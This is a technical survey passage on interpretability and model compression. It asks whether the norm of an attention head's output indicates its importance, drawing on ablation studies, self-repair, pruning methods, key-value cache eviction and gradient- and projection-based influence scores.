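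Choosing which heads to switch off separately for each text makes the test easier to pass than permanent removal would, because a head that is inactive on one text can still be active on the next. For example, switching off the Llama 2-7B head that Guo and colleagues studied harms predictions on code but hardly affects them on Wikipedia articles, so testing it only on Wikipedia would have made it look unnecessary. The researchers chose this head because it was easy to see what activated it, so the experiment doesn't show how common such heads are.

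### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Many researchers distrust zero ablation because it removes both the constant part of a head's output and the variation, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. The proposed explanation is that zeroing even an irrelevant head can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

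Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* compares them on the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K. Zero ablation lowered GSM8K performance by 40.6% and mean ablation by 36.3%. On arithmetic, the drops were 60.2% and 55.4%. Most of the damage therefore came from losing the variation in these heads' outputs, which both methods remove.

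For a head with a small output, zero ablation is less disruptive than mean ablation. It changes the head's output by the length of that output, regardless of the head's average output on other texts. Suppose a head outputs zero on prose and the same vector of length 10 on code, and half the texts are code. Its average output is then a vector of length 5. On prose, zero ablation changes nothing, but mean ablation adds this average vector, which the head never outputs on any text. The usual objection to zero ablation therefore largely does not apply to the inactive-heads study, which zeroes a head only when its output on the current text is small.

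The objection would matter in a test of large outputs, because some of them may be mostly constant. Such a test would have to use both methods to distinguish a model's reliance on a constant from its use of information about the text.

Mean ablation also has problems. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, uses zero ablation partly because the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that an average taken separately for each position can itself contain information about the input. If only one prompt in the dataset is long enough to reach a position, the average there is that prompt's value. The paper instead uses a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible.

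Mean ablation can also have little effect on a head that carries a lot of information. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) mean-ablated the first-layer heads of a small transformer trained on number sequences, and the mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concludes that these heads' outputs don't depend much on their inputs. But the test shows only that any variation in the outputs hardly matters to the prediction, since a head could carry many bits that nothing later in the model uses.

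### Components that make up for a removed head

Ablation can understate a head's importance because the rest of the model may compensate for the loss, an effect known as self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so the effect doesn't require training with parts of the model randomly disabled.

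Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads. They used resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on an unrelated text. If $\Delta \ell$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit, then

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \ell - \Delta D$$

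Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. On a million tokens of ordinary training text, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that removing a helpful head sometimes raised the correct logit.

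Part of the effect comes from the final normalisation step. Ablating a head tends to shorten the residual stream, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies everything that remains. If the divisor changes from $S$ to $S'$ and no later block responds, then

$$\Delta \ell = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

If the correct token's logit is 10, ablation removes a direct contribution of 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the number as a rough guide. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effect, $S/S'$ was above 1 for 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

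This kind of repair depends on the norm of the removed output. It can be large when that output is long and points along the stream, but removing a short output causes little of it because the stream can't shorten by much. Ablation may therefore hide more of the effect of heads with large outputs, which is another difficulty in testing the norm as a measure for those heads.

Other heads can also take over when a head is removed. GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", using three heads that copy the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The correct name's logit lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the copying heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their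 separate effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that, in the intact model, a fully dormant backup head can have the same outputs, gradients and effect when ablated alone as an irrelevant head. The two then have the same output norm as well, and differ only after the main heads are removed. The backups in GPT-2 small weren't fully dormant, since they were already contributing 0.57. But a head that the inactive-heads study can switch off may still become necessary when other heads stop working.

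Some compensation comes from components that were working against the removed head. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of a token the model is already predicting. It attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name-copying task to two of these heads, which have less to suppress once the copying heads are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that zeroed ten heads at once in GPT-2 XL, a much larger model. The rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of the answer's lead, of which 0.51 came from components other than the suppressing heads. When twenty or more heads were removed, those other components restored at least twice as much as the reduced suppression did.

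Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation isn't a reaction to damage. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the total effect on the answer. They then varied the signal in those neurons on a scale $\lambda$, where +1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later component $r$ followed an almost straight line:

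$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope opposes the signal in the intact model and opposes it less when the signal weakens. An experimenter who sees only the ablated model could mistake this reduced opposition for a repair that the ablation triggered.

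On this scale, zero ablation can be a drastic change. If a neuron's value is 4 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one, setting it to 0 on the true statement corresponds to $\lambda = -3$, far beyond the false statement's value at $\lambda = -1$. The straight-line rule holds only between −1 and +1, so it doesn't describe the effect of this ablation. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task, mostly through single neurons and directions, though seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit also fit the rule. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in their audit, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, so the mix of mechanisms probably depends on the task and the kind of ablation.

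### Errors in the ablation itself

An ablation can also fail because the code removes the wrong thing. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found that an existing program for GPT-2 small zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention block's output. The output projection has already mixed the heads by that point, so the slice contains contributions from all 12. The program runs without an error because the block's output has 768 entries, which divide evenly into 12 slices of 64. The correct method zeroes the head's slice before the projection.

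Huang ran both methods on a task where the model sees four words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The same was true in DistilGPT2, a smaller model, where the correlation was 0.001. The code that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues published zeroes heads before the projection, so it doesn't have this fault.

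With the correct method, the ranking of heads was stable. Huang chose the top five heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. The evidence that these heads were specific to copying was weaker. Ablating them also hurt predictions on arithmetic problems, and the extra harm to copying was not reliably greater than for random heads (p = 0.078, and p = 0.274 in a larger rerun). A large ablation effect may therefore mean that the model uses the head for many tasks, or that zeroing it disrupts the model generally.

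Huang's results also show how accuracy can miss the effect of removing a head. GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic problems right, so its accuracy there couldn't fall any further. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right, but accuracy could miss a loss of confidence that left the top answer unchanged. The 12.2% figure for inactive heads rests on MMLU accuracy, so a head could count as inactive even if removing it made the model less sure of hundreds of correct answers without changing any of them. Measuring the log-probability of the correct answers would show whether that happens.

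## Output norm as a guide to pruning and compression

Pruning saves memory by permanently deleting parts of a model, whereas switching off heads separately for each input leaves the model the same size. Engineers need a score to choose which parts to delete, and scores based on the norm work well enough that NVIDIA has used one to produce smaller language models. In the few trials that compare scores under similar conditions, the norm usually does slightly worse than measures of how much an output varies or how much a deletion would change it.

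In a pruning trial, researchers set a budget, such as half the parameters, delete the lowest-scoring parts, and measure the model's loss or accuracy. This tests only whether the parts below the cut-off are the ones the model can best do without. Success is evidence about the parts' influence on performance at that budget, but it doesn't show that the score measures information.

### NVIDIA's Minitron models

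Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, cut NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 15B down to models of about 8 and 4 billion parameters, called Minitron. They ruled out scores based on gradients, which need too much memory and computation at this size. Instead they ran the model forward on 1,024 samples of text and gave head $k$ the score

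$$F_k = \sum_{\text{texts}} \sum_i \big\|z_i^{(k)}\big\|$$

The basic score for a head is the sum of its output norms before the projection, which is their average apart from a constant factor. A plain sum wasn't always the best way to combine the norms, so the final recipe averages them over the positions in each text, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared averages over texts. Similar scores rank the neurons in the feed-forward blocks and the entries of the residual stream. Every layer of a pruned model keeps the same number of heads, so the score only has to rank heads within a layer.

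The method of combining the norms made a large difference. Muralidharan and colleagues pruned the model to the dimensions of an older 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 heads per layer instead of 48. Before retraining, the loss was 7.18 with the final recipe, 8.73 with root-sum-squares in both steps, and 10.55 with the variance in both steps. For heads, the variance version measures how much the length of the output varies, so a head whose output changes direction but not length scores zero. The high loss with this version is therefore not evidence against measuring the variation of the vector itself.

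A loss of 7.18 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,300, so even the best pruned model was almost useless at first. Muralidharan and colleagues retrained it by distillation, in which the smaller model learns to reproduce the original model's next-token probabilities. The table gives the difference between the two models' probabilities before and after retraining on 1.8 billion tokens:

| What they pruned | Before | After |
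|---|---|---|
| Neurons and heads | 5.07 | 0.42 |
| Neurons, heads and stream entries | 6.33 | 0.37 |
| Neurons, heads, stream entries and whole layers | 5.35 | 0.38 |
| Whole layers only | 8.35 | 0.49 |
| Nothing (a new model with random weights) | 12.27 | 2.34 |

The accuracy of a retrained model is a poor guide to the quality of the score that selected its parts, because retraining can shrink or reorder the differences between pruned versions. In one test, the version that was best before retraining was third after it. In another, three ways of choosing which stream entries to delete started with losses between 5.24 and 5.55 and all ended at 1.92. Retraining doesn't always erase such differences. The recipe that started with a loss of 7.18 stayed ahead of the one that started at 8.73.

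Distillation also accounts for much of the final accuracy. With equal computation, a pruned 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.57% on MMLU after ordinary retraining, and a model trained from scratch scored 24.36%, both at the level of guessing. Distillation raised the pruned model's accuracy to 37.81%.

The finished models, after retraining on 94 billion tokens, compare with the original as follows:

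| Model | Heads per layer | MMLU | HellaSwag (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 15B | 48 | 66.6% | 84.6% |
| Minitron 8B | 48 | 63.8% | 80.7% |
| Minitron 4B | 24 | 58.6% | 75.0% |

The 8-billion-parameter model kept all its heads, although the design search included versions with 32. Only the smaller model relies on the head score, and it lost half its heads along with many neurons and stream entries. Muralidharan and colleagues paired each retained head with a deleted one and replaced the retained head with $\text{head}_i + (\text{head}_i - \text{head}_{\text{deleted}})$, which they report improved accuracy. They don't compare the output norm with any other score for heads alone.

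In a follow-up, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) used the same recipe to prune Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B. They left the number of heads unchanged in all three resulting models, having found that narrowing only the other dimensions gave better accuracy. Developers still use the recipe, for instance in *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a compressed model for Polish. But its success provides little evidence about head norms, because the best designs tend to keep every head.

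### Scoring variation instead of length

Deleting a head outright is a permanent zero ablation. An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, use a permanent mean ablation instead, in a method called FLAP. When they delete an entry of a head's output, they add its average contribution to the bias of the output projection. Only the variation around that average is lost, so that is what they score. For entry $j$ of the head outputs before the projection,

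$$S_j = \mathrm{Var}(z_j)\,\|w_j\|^2$$

where $w_j$ is the row of $W_O$ that multiplies this entry. Replacing $z_j$ with its mean $\bar z_j$ changes what the block writes by $(z_j - \bar z_j)\,w_j$, and the average squared length of that change is exactly $S_j$.

FLAP's score includes $W_O$, so, unlike Minitron's, it doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of a head's output before the projection. To score a whole head, An and colleagues standardise the entries' scores within each layer and add up the scores of the head's entries. The sum ignores correlations between entries. Standardising also lets them apply one threshold to the whole model, so that some layers are pruned more than others.

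They compared FLAP with two other methods on LLaMA-7B. Wanda-sp is based on norms: it multiplies the root-sum-square of each entry by the total size of the weights that read it. LLM-Pruner uses gradients. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 12.62 on Wikipedia text, and pruning raised it as follows:

| Method | 20% pruned | 50% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda-sp | 22.12 | 366.43 |
| LLM-Pruner | 19.77 | 112.44 |
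| LLM-Pruner with light retraining | 17.37 | 38.12 |
| FLAP | 14.62 | 31.80 |

FLAP's lead over Wanda-sp looks like a decisive defeat for the norm, but most of it has nothing to do with the score. In a second experiment, An and colleagues gave every score the same compensation for lost averages and varied how they divided the cuts among layers and between attention and feed-forward blocks. These are the perplexities with half of LLaMA-7B pruned:

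| How the cuts are divided | Norm | Variance | Variance weighted by $\lVert w_j\rVert^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally everywhere | 84.79 | 55.41 | 57.57 |
| Equally among layers, by hand between block types | 128.75 | 48.87 | 38.31 |
| By score among layers, by hand between block types | 34.50 | 35.72 | 34.82 |
| By score everywhere | 34.09 | 33.33 | 31.80 |

Adding compensation and flexible cuts to the norm score that Wanda-sp uses lowers perplexity from 366.43 to 34.09. Replacing that score with FLAP's lowers it by only another 2.29. In the third row, the norm does slightly better than either variance score.

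This experiment's design also favours the variance scores. The method restores every average, so a deletion destroys only variation, and a score that includes the average counts something that isn't lost. The norm is the natural score when nothing replaces a deleted output. An and colleagues prune heads and feed-forward neurons together, so their results don't show how the scores compare on heads alone.

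With 20% pruned, Wanda-sp had much worse perplexity than FLAP but higher accuracy, averaging 63.35% on seven common-sense tests, compared with 62.08% for FLAP and 63.25% for the intact model. With 50% pruned, Wanda-sp's average fell to 37.83%, while FLAP's was 50.37%.

### Counting the directions a head uses

In *HiFi*, Gui and Xiao (2023) propose a score they call information richness. They use it to choose which heads to fine-tune for a new task while freezing the rest of the model, so their trial tests which heads are worth training rather than which can be pruned.

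For one text, they arrange a head's outputs before the projection in a matrix with one row per position. A singular value decomposition of this matrix finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value $\sigma_i$, which measures how much of the output lies along it. With the largest values first, the richness is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sigma_i \;\ge\; 0.9\sum_{i}\sigma_i$$

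They average this number over about 300 texts. A head that always writes along one direction scores 1, and a head that writes equally along 64 directions scores 58. Doubling every output doubles every singular value and leaves the score unchanged, so richness doesn't depend on the overall norm. It measures how widely the output is spread over directions, which affects how many bits a head of a given norm can carry through noise.

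Richness doesn't measure information either. A head can have a high richness score if its outputs point in many directions, even when they are too short for any later layer to use. Because the score is computed separately for each text, a head that writes the same vector at every position of a text scores 1, even if that vector identifies the text's language.

Gui and Xiao combine richness with the covariance between the average outputs of each pair of heads in a layer. They treat the heads as a network and rank them with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, which here follows a random walk from head to head. The covariances aren't adjusted for the size of the outputs, so the norm probably affects this ranking. Richness sets only the starting point of the walk. PageRank in the form they give converges to the same answer from any starting point, so richness has no effect on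 the final ranking unless the calculation stops early.

The direct test of richness is therefore an experiment that leaves the covariances out. Gui and Xiao trained three of the 16 heads in each layer of BERT-large and averaged the scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks:

| Heads they trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| Highest PageRank (the full method) | 84.7 |
| Highest richness | 84.1 |
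| Strongest correlations | 83.8 |
| Lowest PageRank | 83.7 |
| Lowest richness | 83.4 |
| Random | 82.4 |

The richest heads did 0.7 points better than the least rich, as they should if richness tracks usefulness. But randomly chosen heads should then fall between the two, and they did one point worse than the least rich, so this is weak evidence for the score. There is no comparison with output norm.

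### Gradients recomputed after each deletion

Deleting one head can change how much the others matter, and a ranking computed once on the intact model takes no account of this. Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, therefore recompute their scores after every deletion. They measure how strongly the length of the model's output vector $F(X)$ responds to small changes in a head's query, key and value matrices, and multiply the three results:

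$$S = G_Q\,G_K\,G_V, \qquad G_Q = \mathbb{E}_X\left\|\frac{\partial \|F(X)\|}{\partial W_Q}\right\|$$

with $G_K$ and $G_V$ defined in the same way. At each step they delete the head with the lowest score. They tested four older models, each on its own classification task. The parameter counts they report for the pruned models imply the following numbers of deleted heads:

| Model | Heads deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
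|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 117 of 144 | 96.82% | 90.08% |
| ALBERT | 3 of 12 (shared by all layers) | 84.48% | 77.76% |
| RoBERTa | 245 of 384 | 87.80% | 86.40% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 105 of 144 | 99.73% | 90.97% |

Greedy-Gnorm kept accuracy higher than attention entropy did in all four models, and it usually did better than random deletion. When Guo and Sheridan deleted heads in the reverse order, accuracy collapsed after a modest number of deletions, so these models do need the heads with high scores.

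It is less clear why the method works. The entropy scores were fixed at the start while the gradient scores were recomputed, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of gradients from that of recomputing. Guo and Sheridan don't test output norm. Their score also depends on how scale is split between $W_V$ and $W_O$, which is arbitrary. Doubling $W_V$ and halving $W_O$ doubles Minitron's score for a head and halves theirs.

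A more direct approach is to mask each head in turn and rank the heads by how much the loss rises, as *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) does. It uses the median of the masked losses because masking a head occasionally causes a huge increase on a few examples. An average output norm does not reveal these cases. The next section compares the norm with such measures of influence, including the gradient score that Michel and colleagues introduced in 2019.

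### Value norms and the key-value cache

Engineers face a similar choice about which tokens to keep in memory. While a model generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text and can take up a lot of memory. Eviction methods permanently delete some of the stored tokens, and early methods kept those that had received the most attention.

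Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, multiply the attention by the size of the value vector, much as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT. If $A_j$ is the attention that token $j$ has received, its score is

$$I_j = A_j\,\|v_j\|_1$$

where $\|v_j\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Using Euclidean length instead made little difference, with an average of 27.70 instead of 28.00 on four question-answering tasks.

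They added this factor to two existing methods. H2O adds up all the attention a token has received, while Scissorhands counts only attention from recent tokens. With half the cache deleted, the value norm improved results on 12 to 14 of 16 long-text tasks, depending on the model and method. Averaged over the 16 tasks, their results are:

| Model and method | Attention only | With value norm | Full cache |
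|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat, H2O | 31.8 | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat, Scissorhands | 31.7 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
| Vicuna-7B, H2O | 30.5 | 31.5 | 31.8 |
| Vicuna-7B, Scissorhands | 29.7 | 31.3 | 31.8 |

Using the norm recovers between about half and three-quarters of the performance lost to eviction. However, only the versions with the norm had a rule to keep the first 20 tokens (40 for Vicuna) in the cache, so some of the gain may come from protecting the start of the prompt.

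Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe needed this rule because their score fails on attention sinks. A sink's value vector is so short that the score marks the token for deletion, but deleting it does serious damage. The reason is that the remaining attention weights must again sum to 1. If the deleted token had weight $p$ and value $v$, and the head's output was $z$, the output changes by

$$z' - z = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(z - v)$$

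The damage from deleting a token depends on the distance between its value vector and the head's output. The length of the value vector is a good substitute for that distance only when the output is close to zero. For example, a sink with weight 0.9 and a value vector of zero has a weighted value norm of zero, yet deleting it makes the head's output ten times as long. Deleting a token whose value vector equals the output changes nothing, however long that vector is.

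Later methods treat the value norm differently. *Compactor* (2025) applies it to every scoring method it tests, and *SelKV* (2026) adopts the argument that a heavily attended token may contribute little. *DepthKV* (2026) uses H2O both with and without the value norm. *AhaKV* (2025) first averages the squared norms over neighbouring tokens, because raw norms vary so much between adjacent tokens that they would break up continuous passages of text. *KVCompose* (2025) found that value norms vary by a factor of up to about 100. It tested scores weighted by these norms but kept attention alone because that was simpler and reliable.

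*DropKV* (2026) replaces the length of the value vector with its distance from the head's output. The closest norm-based competitor, CriticalKV, multiplies attention by the size of the value vector after the output projection. On RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks, DropKV scored 3.28 points higher than CriticalKV on Llama-3.1-8B, 7.34 higher on a Mistral model and 6.34 higher on a Qwen model, with texts of 128,000 tokens and 5% of the cache kept. The two methods also differ in how they weight attention and select tokens, so the distance may not account for the whole gain.

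Scoring tokens one at a time, whether by norm or by distance, also fails to account for errors that cancel when several tokens are deleted. *MomentKV* (2026) shows that the error from deleting a group of tokens is the attention weight they held, multiplied by the difference between their average value vector and that of the remaining tokens. For example, if two tokens have equal weight and their value vectors are far from the average of the rest, but at equal distances in opposite directions, deleting both leaves the head's output unchanged.

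## Output norm compared with measures of influence on the prediction

A head's influence on the prediction depends on the length and direction of its output and on how sensitive the loss is to changes at that point in the model. The norm measures only the length, so it ranks heads by influence only if the other two factors are similar across heads. Several other measures account for direction or sensitivity. Researchers have rarely tested these directly against the norm, but the available results suggest that length alone is a weak guide to influence.

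### The first-order formula

Let $y$ be a head's output at one position, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, which lists how fast the loss rises as each entry of $y$ increases. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to the output changes the loss by about $g\cdot\delta$. Zeroing the output adds $-y$, so

$$\Delta L \approx -\,g\cdot y = -\,\|g\|\,\|y\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the output and the gradient. A helpful output points partly against the gradient, so its cosine is negative and zeroing it raises the loss.

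Suppose the loss gradient has length 0.1 at the outputs of two heads. The first head's output has length 10 and a cosine of −0.05 with the gradient, so zeroing it raises the loss by 0.05. The second head's output has length 2 and a cosine of −0.8, so zeroing it raises the loss by 0.16. The second head has more than three times the influence of the first, although its output is a fifth as long. A cosine as small as 0.05 isn't unusual, since two random directions in a stream of 768 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value.

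A cosine is at most 1 in absolute value, so to first order an output's influence is at most $\|g\|\,\|y\|$. The norm therefore limits influence much as it limits information. An output with a small norm can't have much influence unless the loss is unusually sensitive to it, while one with a large norm may have a lot of influence or none. This fits the finding that models can do without many heads whose outputs are small.

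For mean ablation, the formula uses $y-\mu$ instead of $y$, where $\mu$ is the head's average output, so the constant part of an output has no influence by this measure. The product $g\cdot y$ also avoids the scaling problem of norms measured before the output projection. Rescaling a head so that its output doubles in length makes the loss half as sensitive to each entry, so the product stays the same.

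The formula assumes that the gradient stays constant while the output shrinks to zero. This assumption is least accurate for outputs with large norms, and it can fail badly when the model is confident. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, the right one leads by 7 logits, and a single head supplies the whole lead. The right token has a probability of 99.9%, so the loss is barely sensitive to small changes, and the formula predicts that zeroing the head will raise the loss by 0.006. Zeroing the head actually makes the two tokens equally likely and raises the loss by 0.69.

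*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) applied first-order estimates to all 1,600 heads of Qwen3-14B as the model assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The estimates agreed only moderately with exact ablation, so Saha Roy used them to choose which heads to ablate, not as the final measure.

### Michel and colleagues' gradient score

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, turned the first-order formula into a score for pruning. They multiply each head's output by a mask $\xi_h$, which is 1 normally and 0 if the head is removed, and measure how sensitive the loss is to the mask:

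$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,y_h(x)\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial y_h(x)}\right|$$

Here $y_h(x)$ is the head's output on input $x$. Taking the absolute value for each input keeps a head's helpful and harmful effects on different inputs from cancelling in the average. Scoring all heads takes one forward and one backward pass over the data, which is about as much compute as training on the same data. The norm needs only the forward pass. Michel and colleagues also rescale the scores within each layer, so the rescaled scores, like norms divided by the layer average, can't be used to tell whether a whole layer does little.

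Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with those that had the lowest scores. They could remove about 40% of the heads in a BERT model and 20% in an English-to-French translation model without noticeable harm, but removing more caused a sharp decline in performance. Ranking heads by this score also worked better than ranking them by the damage from removing each head alone, probably because removing a single head usually changes performance so little that much of the second ranking is noise.

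In a later trial of the gradient score, *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 48 heads on each of 40 datasets and removed 10, 20, 30 or 40 heads. Removing the lowest-scored heads first gave the best result in 116 of the 160 comparisons, random removal in 33, and removing the highest-scored heads first in 11. On average, removing the highest-scored heads first did significantly more damage than random removal. The experiments on inactive heads provide no such evidence for the norm, because they never deliberately removed the heads with the largest outputs. But neither trial of the gradient score included the norm, so they don't show which measure is better.

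### Projecting a head's output onto the vocabulary

The gradient has a simple form if nothing comes between the head and the logits. Let $u_v$ be the row of the final matrix that produces the logit of token $v$, let $p(v)$ be that token's probability, and let $t$ be the right token. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, set the last normalisation aside and derive

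$$g = -(1-p(t))\,u_t + \sum_{v\neq t} p(v)\,u_v$$

They treat the first term as dominant and score a head by $u_t\cdot h$, its direct contribution to the correct token's logit. This replaces the gradient with a fixed direction and needs no backward pass. However, the weights in the second term also add up to $1-p(t)$, so ignoring that term is safe only if the other tokens' vectors largely cancel. If one other token has nearly all the remaining probability, a head that adds 2 to both tokens' logits has almost no effect on the loss, despite its large direct contribution to the correct token's logit. In that case, the difference between the head's contributions to the two logits is a better measure.

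Gema and colleagues used the projection to find heads that retrieve facts from a long text when the answer doesn't simply repeat the text's words. In their illustration, one head gives the relevant words an attention weight of 0.30 but contributes almost nothing to the answer's logit, while another gives them 0.08 and contributes 1.3. A head's full score is its contribution from the relevant passage minus the average contribution from a stretch of equal length elsewhere.

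Disabling the 50 heads with the highest scores on the new projection-based measure in Qwen3-8B reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method, which uses attention, left an overlap of 0.292. When the new measure used attention weights instead of projections, disabling the 50 heads it chose left 0.148. Direction therefore added useful information in this model, but in Gemma-3-27B the attention version did more damage when 20 or 50 heads were disabled.

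Gema and colleagues also tested heads with strongly negative scores. They report that these heads contribute just as much to the answer's logit, mostly from irrelevant parts of the text, and that disabling up to 50 of them did little harm. This doesn't show that a large output in the right direction can be dispensable, because the test replaced each head's query with an average query instead of removing its output. The head still attended to the text, so a contribution that it collects from all over the text could survive.

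The projection is better at identifying influential groups of heads than influential individual heads. Gema and colleagues measured each head's causal effect by activation patching. Of the ten heads with the largest effects, only two were also in the projection's top ten in Qwen3-8B, and only three in Gemma-3-12B. One likely reason is that the projection omits any effect a head has through later layers.

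*VISIT* combines the projection with the norm, using 100 factual prompts that GPT-2 medium completes correctly. It finds that only the few heads with the largest norms share many tokens with their block's output. This is partly guaranteed, because the block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. Suppose one of the 16 heads in a GPT-2 medium layer writes a vector of length 10, the other 15 write vectors of length 1, and all 16 are at right angles to each other. The sum then has a cosine of 0.93 with the long vector and 0.09 with each short one, so the long vector would determine most of the block's top tokens even if the block had no effect on the prediction.

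The overlap with the model's final prediction is more informative, but without ablation it can't establish that the heads with the largest output norms cause the prediction, only that they agree with it.

### Closeness to the layer's output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, give two reasons why the norm can misjudge a contribution to a sum. It ignores direction, and it squares each entry, so a few entries with unusually large values can dominate it. Their method, ALTI, instead measures how close each contribution is to the total. If a layer's attention step produces the vector $o$, including the residual connection and normalisation, and token $j$ contributes $a_j$, the token's share is

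$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ \|o\|_1 - \|o-a_j\|_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|o\|_1 - \|o-a_k\|_1)}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Multiplying the matrices of shares from successive layers gives each input token's share in the final representation.

They tested ALTI by deleting the tokens it ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of BERT's original answer fell. They compared it with GlobEnc, which uses norms, and with five scores based on gradients. A larger fall means that the method found tokens on which the answer depended more:

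| Task | Norms (GlobEnc) | Best gradient score | ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short sentences (SST-2) | 0.174 | 0.223 | 0.317 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.118 | 0.111 | 0.255 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.207 | 0.214 | 0.308 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.251 | 0.317 | 0.372 |

ALTI did much better than GlobEnc on all four tasks. However, GlobEnc also includes a later normalisation step, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference. The test also concerns input tokens rather than heads, and a measure that ranks tokens well may not rank heads as well.

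ALTI can also give odd results when contributions cancel. Take the earlier example of three heads that write 10, −9 and 2 along one line, for a total of 3. The first two are both too far from 3 to get any credit, so ALTI assigns the whole output to the third head, which a norm ranks last. Neither result describes well what would happen if one of the first two heads were removed. Removing the first would change the total from 3 to −7, and removing the second would change it to 12.

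Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) combined ALTI with a measure of direction in a DeBERTa model that classifies prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack a language model with hidden instructions. To score a head, they project its output onto the difference between the two class directions, then multiply the projection by the head's share within its layer and by the layer's share in the model. Both shares are based on ALTI's measure.

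They selected six heads in each of three ways and ablated them, first for prompts that the model correctly flagged as attacks and then for prompts that it correctly passed as harmless. The table shows how much each ablation reduced the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and was about 0.91 for the intact model:

| How they chose the six heads | Chosen on detected attacks | Chosen on harmless prompts |
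|---|---|---|
| Contribution alone | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Direction alone | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Both combined | 0.014 | 0.009 |

Ablating the heads selected by contribution alone never did the most damage, which is weak evidence that the output norm should be combined with direction. But the combined score wasn't consistently better than direction alone, and it counts the norm twice, because the projection already grows with it. All the effects are small, and Bouger and colleagues report no ablation of random heads, a control that Huang considers necessary for a causal claim.

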